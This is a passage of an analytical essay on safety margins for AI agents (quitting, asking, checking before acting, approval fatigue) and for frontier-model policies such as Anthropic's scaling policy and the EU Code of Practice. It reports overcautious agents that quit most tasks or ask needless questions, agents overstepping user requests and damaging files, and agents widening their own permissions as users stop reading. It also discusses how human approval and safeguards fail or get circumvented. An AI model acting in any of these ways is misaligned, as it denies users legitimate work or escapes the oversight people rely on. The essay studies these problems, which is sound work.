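An easier remedy is to add an instruction about quitting. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 models on 144 risky scenarios with three versions of the instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

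In one scenario, the agent's task is to send a user's entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. In the paper's example, the agent with no quit option uses the first address. With the optional version, it notices the ambiguity but still uses the first address. With the strict version, it stops and asks which address the user meant.

Averaged over all the models, the strict version raised safety by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The averages hide large differences:

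| Model | Safety, no quit option | Safety, strict version | Helpfulness, no quit option | Helpfulness, strict version | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 | 2.23 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 1.87 | 1.18 | 0.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 | 2.13 | 1.98 | 1.92 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 8% |

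The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The open-weight models gained much less safety and became slightly more helpful, so the average loss in helpfulness across all the models was 0.03.

Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks but was rated as helpful as before. This is largely because a justified quit earns 2 out of 3 points for helpfulness, about twice the model's average without the option to quit. The judge must have given fewer than 2 points to more than a quarter of its quits, or its average would have been higher than 1.05. Every scenario also had an underspecified instruction, so the study can't show how often the same wording about quitting would stop an agent on a clear and harmless task. The small loss in helpfulness is therefore not good evidence that quitting makes agents only slightly less useful.

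A language model, Qwen3-32B, simulated the tools' responses and scored both safety and helpfulness. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the study doesn't cover the best models in AgentAbstain or later ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-5 started out much safer than the others and gained less than the proprietary models did on average. Newer models may therefore benefit less, but the evidence for this comes from only one model.

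Permission to stop can also make an agent stop too early. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested small models on questions where the information source failed three times and then recovered. When Qwen3-8B had permission to answer without evidence, it answered 55% of those questions before the source had returned any real result.

### Execute, ask or refuse

An agent that quits a task because one address is unclear wastes the rest of the work, when a single question might clear up the address. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) built a small model that reviews each action an agent proposes and chooses whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. The model is meant to ask about actions that are acceptable if the user really wants them, and to refuse those that are unacceptable whatever the user wants.

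The model assigns a probability to each choice. Call these p_E for execute, p_A for ask and p_R for refuse. If p_R is the largest, the action is off. Otherwise the system executes it if

p_E / (p_E + p_A) ≥ τ

and asks if not. The operator can adjust the threshold τ without retraining the model. With probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the ratio is 0.61, so the system executes the action at τ = 0.5 and asks at τ = 0.68.

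τ is closely related to the risk tolerance α. If the probabilities are accurate, and leaving refusals aside, the cheapest threshold is

τ = cost of a wrongful action / (cost of a wrongful action + cost of a needless question)

which is 1 − α in the cost formula from the first section. A wrongful action 19 times as bad as a needless question gives τ = 0.95. The researchers instead chose a "balanced" τ that minimises the sum of the two error rates. It came to 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Those values imply that a wrongful action is 3.5 times, exactly as and 0.6 times as bad as a needless question. For a password manager, 3.5 seems far too low. An operator could also choose τ from labelled past cases, as with the calibrated cut-offs in the last section.

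Under this rule, p_R has no effect unless it is the largest of the three probabilities. With p_E = 0.50, p_R = 0.45 and p_A = 0.05, the ratio is 0.91 and the system executes the action at most settings, even though the model's probability that it should refuse is nearly as high. A separate cap on p_R would fix this.

At τ = 0.68, Safety Sentry asked about 5.1% of the actions it should have executed, and executed 5.0% of those it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate general model in the comparison, had rates of 13.5% and 14.8%. The agents acted on real software that the researchers hosted and filled with invented data, which is more realistic than emulated tools. But two language models supplied the labels, with the researchers settling disagreements and checking the whole test set. Safety Sentry was trained on similar labels and the other models weren't, so part of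 its lead may just come from training on the labelling scheme.

On an email service absent from its training, Safety Sentry's rate of needless questions rose to 16.5% and its rate of wrongful executions to 7.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 had a lower rate of needless questions on that service (11.5%) but a higher rate of wrongful executions (20.5%). The unfamiliar service therefore affected Safety Sentry's users mainly through more interruptions, which are better than wrongful executions as long as users still read the questions.

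General models also interrupt unnecessarily. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on scheduling and allocation problems for which a solver could compute the right response. Models that could recognise when a request needed clarification still intervened when an acceptable action was already available.

### When people stop reading

Asking protects the user only if the user reads the question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

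In a better test, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command to see whether they would notice. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected only six of the commands it allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

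Asking less often can therefore stop more dangerous commands. Suppose a dangerous command comes up after 60 harmless ones. If the agent asks about every command, the person rejects the dangerous one about 5% of the time. If a filter asks about a tenth of harmless commands and 90% of dangerous ones, the person will have seen only about six prompts by then. If they are still as alert as people are early in a session, they reject the dangerous command 17% of the time when asked about it. The overall rejection rate is then about 15%, three times the rate without the filter but still poor.

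These figures come from a company promoting its own product, and the testers weren't protecting their own code, but independent evidence is consistent with them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had let the agent's actions through automatically. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompts gave users too little information, typically because they showed a command but not its effect on the files.

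Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough by itself to make people stop excessive actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of the excessive ones. Others first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw 11 prompts on average but let through about 60% of the excessive actions. They had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and they then approved most of the excessive actions.

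Even the 40% group did far better than Anthropic's testers. There were at most 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third should have been refused. People seem to review reasonably well under those conditions, but the conditions will rarely hold with a competent agent, because nearly everything it proposes is fine.

User fatigue also makes approvals less reliable as data for learning constraints. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An agent that labels every approved action "safe" would widen its own permissions as its user stopped paying attention.

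### Finding out before acting

Often the agent could resolve its uncertainty without asking the user. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) describes an agent that has to delete temporary files and email someone to say it has finished. Its stored notes list the folder as disposable and give the recipient's address, but the folder may now hold shared results and the address may be out of date. Asking the user "are you sure?" may not resolve either doubt, but the agent can resolve both by looking up who owns the folder and checking the address in a directory.

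SafeCommit keeps a list of possible situations that fit the evidence and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. This resembles the worst-case guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, except that SafeCommit uses past cases to determine which situations stay on the list. If no action passes, the system looks for a harmless check that uses few resources and is most likely to rule out the situations that prevent it from acting. If no check is worthwhile, it waits, hands over to a person or gives up.

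In a simulation with a 5% risk tolerance, the results were:

| Rule | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest possibility | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0 |
| Make one random check if in doubt, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0.64 |
| Act only if safe in every possibility, without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 0 |
| The same, with targeted checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0.55 |

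The third rule is in effect a wide safety margin, and it stops more than half of the tasks. Adding about one check for every two tasks recovers nearly all of the stopped tasks with almost no extra harm. Most of this gain comes from checking at all, since random checks also achieve it. The stricter rule then roughly halves the remaining errors.

No language model took part in this test. Each case had three to six possible situations, and the checks always gave the right answer. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true situation off the list of possibilities in 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%, and no recalibration could have corrected that. The guarantee covers only a single decision, so the risk still builds up over a long task.

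*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that a check is worthwhile only if it could change what the agent does next. In the folder example from the guardrail section, the chance that deletion does harm averaged 1.4% across the three theories. Suppose that harm counts as a loss of 1,000, leaving the folder in place as a loss of 10, and a conclusive check for other copies as a loss of 1. Without a check, the agent should leave the folder in place, because deleting it has an expected loss of 14. With the check, the expected loss falls to about 1.1. If the harm counted as a loss of only 50, deleting immediately would have an expected loss of 0.7, so the check would not be worthwhile. On a tool-use benchmark, the paper's method cut the cost of checking by 33.9% compared with a fixed policy, without stopping more safe actions.

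An agent also has to think of the right check. *SafeCommit* lets a language model help propose the possible situations, but a model that has misread the request may never list the one that matters. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to counter this by having the agent use read-only checks to look for evidence against its own reading of the task before it changes anything.

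Even reading can cause harm, as when opening a single-use link uses it up. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, built an artificial puzzle in which reading a "trap" record can make a fact permanent when the agent still needs to change it. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and an older, smaller GPT model read the trap record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes. A reminder attached to every record prevented most of these mistakes in the three newer models, but a single reminder in the rules prevented only a third to a half.

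## Safety margins in company policies and the EU Code of Practice

The last section was about whether an agent should take a particular action while doing a job such as clearing out a folder. AI companies also need a margin for the model as a whole, between what tests have shown it can do and the capability at which it would become dangerous. Here the harm threshold T is a level of ability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. A company wants to add safeguards or stop training before a model reaches T, but it doesn't know exactly where T is or how close the model is to it.

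### The sixfold buffer of 2023

Anthropic (2023) quantified this margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the one below. Claude 2, the company's latest model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could gather resources and survive without human help. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

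A model gains abilities throughout its training, and thorough tests are slow, so a company could train past the threshold between two tests. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger before a model reaches the threshold, and measured this margin in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to produce the same model with older training methods. If a new method is twice as efficient, a model trained with it has twice the effective compute of a model trained with the old method on the same computing power.

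The policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Its sixfold buffer meant that the tests should trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

The buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and the tests trigger at 100. A model that passes at 99 has its next test at 396. That test triggers, and training can safely continue for a while as staff finish the analysis. With a fourfold buffer, the tests would trigger at 150, and a model that passed at 149 would have its next test at 596, only 4 units before it became dangerous.

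This reasoning explains why the buffer had to exceed four, but not why it should be six. In the worst case, a buffer of six leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for error. Under the quantile rule, that is enough for a 5% risk tolerance only if the company is 95% sure of the dangerous level to within a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. Nobody could have known the level that precisely for a kind of model that didn't yet exist.

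The buffer also has to cover under-elicitation, the failure to bring out everything a model can do. If testers get only the performance of a model with half the effective compute, the tests trigger at 200 instead of 100. If the tests fall at random points within the fourfold interval, about 21% of models will then have already passed 600 when they first trigger one. If testers get only the performance of a model with a third of the effective compute, that share rises to half. The policy acknowledged that nobody could yet put a true upper limit on what a model can do.

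If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was to pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic could replace it and resume training. If the model had already exceeded the threshold, staff would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them. The policy did not require an equally thorough review when a model narrowly avoided triggering a test. Reviewing one kind of result more thoroughly can bias the results, just as it would if fisheries managers rechecked only the assessments that lowered a catch limit.

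### Why Anthropic dropped the number

In October 2024, the second version of the policy removed the sixfold buffer. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a precise buffer remained a goal, but the science of testing was too immature to predict how large it should be.

On a web page that tracks changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's first year and found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish a sixfold buffer. Staff had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead. Some tests also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, and one round of tests was three days late. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk, because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but it conceded that numerical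 predictions might become necessary later.

The tests fell short partly because the company had to extrapolate. Designing a test with a sixfold buffer requires knowing how a dangerous model would have scored with a sixth of its effective compute, and no dangerous model existed. Effective compute is also only a proxy for dangerous capabilities. The 2023 policy suggested tracking it through measures such as how well a model predicts text, which can improve steadily while a specific skill, such as planning an attack, improves suddenly.

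In place of the number, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to make the case that a model was "sufficiently far below" each threshold, and unlikely to reach it without surprising advances in widely available ways of enhancing a finished model. The company allowed some headroom in case somebody stole the model and improved it in the months after testing, but said such effects were very difficult to estimate. Its forecasts of future test results were informal.

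The policy kept the fourfold interval, so it still specified how often to test, but it no longer specified how early the tests should trigger. It also lengthened the three-month interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

The new version also put the burden of proof on the company. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. NatureScot's default for bird buffers works the same way. Anthropic's rule protects better than the sixfold buffer did in one respect, because poor tests no longer count in a model's favour. But the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decided whether the case was good enough, and the phrase "sufficiently far" is too vague for an outsider to tell when they were wrong.

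### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for some of its models as a precaution. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". The models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it.

Biology was the main example. The models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Drug researchers can wait for the first volunteer's results before giving the drug to the next, but AI companies have not been waiting for trial results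 before releasing more powerful models.

Acting on ambiguous evidence made sense because the safeguards were manageable. They included programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and Anthropic says the burden on its operations was reasonable. Under the cost formula from the first section, even a modest probability of danger justified the safeguards, because adding them needlessly would do much less harm than missing a real danger.

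This may not hold at higher levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND that calls the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible". If a company can't build the safeguards, acting as though a model has passed the threshold means stopping, which makes the rule far harder to follow.

### Version 3.0 and the threshold for AI research

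Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

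| Version | In force from | Margin below the threshold | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sixfold in effective compute | Tests every fourfold increase and every three months |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | "Sufficiently far", with no number | Full tests after a fourfold increase or six months of other improvements |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | February 2026 | No set size; the company argues its case in Risk Reports | A Risk Report every three to six months |

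Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic still promises to delay development if necessary when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model. It makes the same promise when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Outside those situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

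The company has had the most trouble with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant progress itself or the productivity of researchers, and in April version 3.1 clarified that it meant progress. In July, version 3.4 added that the overall pace has to accelerate. Suppose effective compute has been growing ninefold a year, would have slowed to threefold without AI's help, and stays at ninefold because of it. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold isn't met because the overall pace hasn't increased. The revision makes sense if the concern is runaway acceleration, but it is hard to maintain a margin below a threshold whose definition changes twice in five months.

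The current threshold would be met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that plausibly comes largely from automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

Counting expected progress creates a margin in time, because the company can declare the threshold met before the acceleration arrives. But the policy doesn't specify how soon or how probable the doubling must be. "Expected" ordinarily means more likely than not, which corresponds to a risk tolerance of 50%, and at that tolerance the quantile rule leaves no margin. A company that wanted a margin would declare the threshold met at a lower probability, perhaps 10%.

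A buffer in effective compute also runs out sooner when progress speeds up. In the policy's example of a doubled rate of progress, effective compute grows 81-fold a year instead of ninefold. A sixfold buffer would last almost ten months at the slower rate but less than five at the faster one. At that faster rate, effective compute would grow ninefold between two Risk Reports six months apart, which is more than the old buffer allowed. The policy partly covers this by requiring a separate analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed publicly.

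Meeting the threshold has milder consequences than it would have had in 2023. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development and closer checks on its models' behaviour. The policy defines a model that crosses the threshold as "highly capable". If a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, an outside review becomes compulsory. If the company declared the threshold met because of models it expected to build, it would be unclear whether any existing model counted as highly capable.

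### The margin in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to such models. They can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its part on safety and security.

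Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a company normally defines measurable, capability-based risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". This margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for three kinds of uncertainty. The Code leaves the size of the margin to the company, and the last column below lists evidence that could help to set it.

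| What the margin allows for | Example in the Code | Evidence a company could use |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the source of the risk | Capabilities improve after the assessment | How much earlier models' scores rose in the months after testing |
| Weak assessments | Under-elicitation | How far later tests of earlier models exceeded the first results |
| Failing safeguards | Someone circumvents or disables them | How often attackers succeeded in trials |

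The Code also mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Ralston and colleagues did something similar for fish stocks when they measured how much successive assessments disagreed. A company that has tested a dozen models could do the same, although its testing methods may have changed too much for the older results to be a good guide.

The Code doesn't explain how to combine the three uncertainties. Suppose each has a 5% chance of at least doubling the risk. Multiplying the three factors of two gives a margin of eight. If the uncertainties are independent and lognormal, a margin of about 3.3 is enough for an overall tolerance of 5%. But they probably aren't independent. A prompting trick that the testers missed may appear later as a gain in capability, and may also help attackers get past the safeguards. The right margin in this example would then be closer to eight.

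A company may not have a number to multiply, because Measure 3.4 allows it to describe a risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". If the highest acceptable rating is "moderate", the smallest possible margin is a whole category, which would mean accepting only "low" risks. That margin could be too wide for a well-understood risk and too narrow for a poorly understood one.

Measure 4.2 allows a company to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they aren't, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, it has to act first, for example by adding safeguards or restricting the model's release. Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The report has to include details of the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

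### Who decides what is "appropriate"

The European Commission has been able to enforce these obligations with fines since 2 August 2026, but models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's answers to questions about the Code, last updated in July 2026, don't mention safety margins. Its *General FAQ* says the AI Office may issue guidance to clarify concepts in the Code and will review the Code at least every two years. According to the Commission, companies that have signed the Code also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to make sure they apply it consistently.

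In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked the AI Office to go beyond occasional reviews and give continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology changes. Safety margins seem an obvious subject for that guidance, since two companies could use very different margins for the same risk and both call them appropriate.

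Anthropic's scaling policy isn't enough to determine how the company interprets Measure 4.1, because Anthropic covers legal requirements in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has drafted an example of the framework a developer might write under the Code. The example's outline lists "appropriate safety margins", using the same adjective as the Code. Companies submit the details under Measure 7.2 to the AI Office, so outsiders may not be able to compare those details.

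### Lost commitment or false precision

A numerical margin is useful because people can see when a company misses it. Anthropic could report that some of its tests hadn't been designed for a sixfold buffer because its policy specified one. If the policy had only required a model to be "sufficiently far" from danger, Anthropic would have had no shortfall to report. A vague standard is also easier to relax under commercial pressure, since the people who judge whether it has been met work for the company that wants to release the model. Fisheries managers face similar pressure, but because they state their buffer for widow rockfish as a number, one tonne, readers can see how small it is.

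Anthropic's defence is that a numerical margin is of little use if nobody can measure the distance it refers to. For at least one domain, the company's policy specified a sixfold buffer, but the company could not tell whether it actually had one. A number can also reassure people when it is on the wrong scale, as TeGenero's use of 1/500 of the monkeys' dose did. It can also divert effort, as when the three-month deadline led teams to test frequently at the expense of quality.

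*Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively proposes defining the margin by the risk itself. It would set the ASL-3 threshold at a hundredth of the risk that defines ASL-4, both measured before any safeguards. If ASL-4 began at a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, ASL-3 would begin at one in a million. A company would then have to state how much risk it accepts, which a buffer in effective compute never required. But nobody can yet estimate such small risks for an AI model. In the example from Ord and colleagues, the chance of a flaw in the argument added one in a million to the risk by itself, enough to reach the ASL-3 threshold.

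The defence is convincing about the sixfold buffer but not about numbers in general. The σ that fisheries scientists use for poorly studied stocks is a guess, but it is public, and the fleet knows how much catch it gives up as a result. An AI company can't measure how far a model is from a danger that nobody has observed, but it can publish how much it expects test scores to rise by the next assessment and later report how much they rose.

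Under Measure 7.2, a company could state that its justification no longer holds if outside testers get a score more than a set amount above the company's own best, or if attackers get past the safeguards at more than a set rate. The AI Office could check either condition without knowing where the harm threshold lies.
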